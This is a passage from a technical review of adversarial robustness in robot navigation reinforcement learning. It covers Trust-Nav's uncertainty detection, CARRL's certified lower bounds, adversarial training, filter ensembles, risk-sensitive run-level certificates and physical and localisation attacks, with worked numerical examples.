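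This is consistent with the theory, which Feng and colleagues accept for unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, and practical methods only approximate the posterior, so the slopes need not cancel. In Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack that averaged ten sampled networks at each step broke every method.

Trust-Nav benefits even less directly from the theory, because it computes its mean action with one network that uses the mean weights, rather than averaging the outputs of many networks. Its mean and variance are also fixed functions of the input, so the robot can compute them in a single pass, without the repeated sampling that dropout requires. An attacker with the weights can likewise get exact gradients of both from a single pass, so attacking the signal also takes little computation.

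A fairer test of Trust-Nav would use a multi-step attack, check that the gradients are not zero, and increase the attack's strength until the policy fails. The attack should target the variance as well as the action. If detection still worked, that would be much better evidence than the current curves.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Some defences do not try to recognise an attack. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method that assumes every observation may be wrong by up to a known amount. Two years earlier, the same researchers had developed the collision planner that penalises variance.

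CARRL starts from a trained network that estimates the value of each available action, meaning the return the robot can expect after taking it. An ordinary policy picks the action with the highest value at the observed input. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over every true input within the allowed error, then picks the action with the highest bound. If each input i can be wrong by at most ε_i, the bound is

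$$Q_l(a) = A_a\cdot s + b_a - \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|$$

Here s is the observation, and the linear function with slopes A_a and constant b_a never exceeds the network's value for action a within the allowed range. The sum is the most that an attack of this size could lower that function's value.

Suppose a pedestrian's position may be wrong by 0.1 m in one direction. For going straight, the linear function gives 0.9 at the observed position and changes by 3 per metre. For turning, it gives 0.7 and changes by 0.5 per metre. The lower bounds are 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the robot turns.

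CARRL finds the linear function by carrying upper and lower limits through the network. A ReLU unit whose input is certainly positive or certainly negative needs no approximation. If the input could lie between −1 and 3, CARRL replaces the bend with two parallel lines, the lower of which is 0.75z. At z = −1 this line gives −0.75, but the true output is zero. Larger allowed errors leave more units with inputs that could be positive or negative, so the bounds become more pessimistic.

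The method also provides a certificate, a limit on how much value the robot could lose compared with the best action for the true input. The certificate holds for any attack within the allowed error, including one by someone who knows the method. But it is based on the network's own value estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct after training. If the network overestimates the value of driving past a pedestrian, the certificate will not prevent a collision.

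CARRL was tested in simulated pedestrian avoidance, with 11 possible headings and errors only in the other agent's position. A one-step attack pushed the robot towards its worst action. Allowing for larger errors reduced collisions under both attack and noise. The reward rose as this allowance increased to about 0.1 and dropped significantly above about 0.2. With an allowance of 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

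On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, an attack reduced the ordinary policy's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. In both tasks, the best allowance was close to the size of the attack, but that size would be unknown on a real robot. The computation is fast enough for a small robot, although each decision in pedestrian avoidance took 1.85 milliseconds instead of 0.30.

CARRL would probably be less practical with raw laser scans, because the subtracted sum grows with the number of inputs. In the earlier example of a linear unit that reads 1,200 laser values, that sum was 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal in these tests. Everett and colleagues tested image input in the video game Pong, but the attacker could only shift the ball, so CARRL could check every possible position.

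The suggested allowance for Gaussian noise is two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors in a single reading. It covers both coordinates of a pedestrian's position about 91% of the time if their errors are independent. With 1,200 independent beams, at least one reading would almost always fall outside the allowance.

### Training on attacks and filtering them out

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the network to perform well despite them. For a loss J, a correct or preferred output y and a maximum perturbation size ε, the goal is

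$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\eta\|\leq\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds a harmful perturbation η, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ. Feng and colleagues consider this the only approach whose robustness in experiments has held up under years of scrutiny at the usual attack strengths. One variant for policies perturbs the observation to make the worst action more likely, then trains the policy on the resulting experience.

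Adversarial training assumes that attacks after deployment resemble those used in training. It also needs a reward that ranks outcomes sensibly under attack. Without one, a robot may learn to keep driving on readings that should make it stop, as the policy that became reckless after training with noise shows. UACER, described earlier, also trains against an adversary, but one that disturbs the body rather than the sensors.

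Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, leave the policy unchanged and clean up its input. Their ensemble consists of three filters, not several policies. One adds random noise, another reconstructs the observation with a network trained on clean data, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation. The policy receives the average of the three results. In simulated motorway driving, over 100 runs per condition, the collision rates were:

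| Condition | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 1% |
| FGSM, no filter | 50% | 69% |
| FGSM, single filters | 24–26% | 39% |
| FGSM, average of three filters | 9% | 2% |

The average reward on the highway recovered from 5.9 to 18.4, a large improvement but still well below the 30.6 achieved without an attack. The random-noise filter does not remove the perturbation, so about a third of it would remain in the average over the three filters even if the other two removed it completely.

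The algorithm printed in Mohan and colleagues' paper computes the attack on the policy without its filters, so their results show only that the filters help against an attacker who does not know about them. An attack computed through the filters could be much more effective. Their tables also don't report results for the filters without an attack, which would show how much the filters reduce performance in normal driving.

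### A guarantee for the whole run

CARRL's certificate covers one decision at a time. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, calculate a guaranteed minimum for a whole run. They measure performance by the exponential utility of the return R:

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

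A negative β gives heavy weight to rare bad outcomes. Suppose one policy always returns 10, while another returns 20 in 90% of runs and −20 in the other 10%. The second has the higher average, 16, but with β = −0.1 its utility is only 1.5, compared with 10 for the first. For a robot that occasionally crashes, this measure is more informative than the average reward.

The guarantee requires a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. A small attack shifts the distribution of these noisy observations only slightly, which limits how much the attack can change the distribution of whole runs. Li and colleagues use this limit to derive a lower bound on the utility.

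The attacker has a fixed perturbation budget for the whole run. If that budget is a total Euclidean length of 0.5 and a run has 100 steps with ten laser values each, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change each value by only about 0.016. Trust-Nav's strongest attack changes every value by 0.1, which would need a budget of about 3.2 over such a run. A guarantee for a budget that seems large can therefore cover only weak attacks when they last the whole run.

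Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed minimum, especially for larger budgets, but too much risk aversion made the policy overly conservative and lowered the minimum again. They tested standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, not navigation. Among the methods in these experiments that don't use an alarm, only CARRL was tested on avoiding pedestrians, and only in simulation.

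### From altered readings to altered objects

FGSM changes every input separately and recalculates the changes for each new observation. An attacker who can only change the robot's surroundings, not the data passing from the sensor to the network, has much less control. A sticker occupies part of the camera image, and its appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting. A mirror or a dark surface can alter a group of neighbouring laser readings, but it cannot shift each of 1,200 beams by a chosen amount.

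Physical attacks are still possible. Mohan and colleagues cite stickers that made vision systems misread stop signs, and Everett and colleagues cite an attack that made an autonomous vehicle swerve into another lane. Unlike the changes in FGSM, these do not have to be small, provided people nearby do not recognise them as an attack.

Attacks do not have to affect the whole scan either. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared two attacks with the same perturbation budget on a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot strayed a little but reached its goal when the attack was spread evenly over the inputs, but ran into hazards and failed when the attack was concentrated in front of it. This illustration shows only one path per attack, but it suggests that an attack limited to one part of the scene can do more harm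 than a uniform one.

Attacks can also target the localisation system, which compares the robot's camera image with a database to work out where the robot is. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) altered the camera image so that the system retrieved images of the wrong place. They report that this also worked in real robotic environments, but the method makes small changes to the digital image and requires full knowledge of the localisation network. A navigation policy that received the wrong position might not become uncertain, because the position would look normal.

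A local attack may barely affect the uncertainty signal. Suppose a scan has 1,180 readings of 0.5 and 20 readings of 0.1 from a nearby pillar. If an attacker raises the pillar's readings to 0.5 to match the background, the squared input length rises from 295.2 to 300, or by 1.6%. In a first layer that reads the whole scan, the variance would rise by the same percentage, less than half the increase from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. CARRL with an allowance of 0.1 would not cover this attack either. Although the other 1,180 readings are correct, the pillar's 20 readings change by 0.4.
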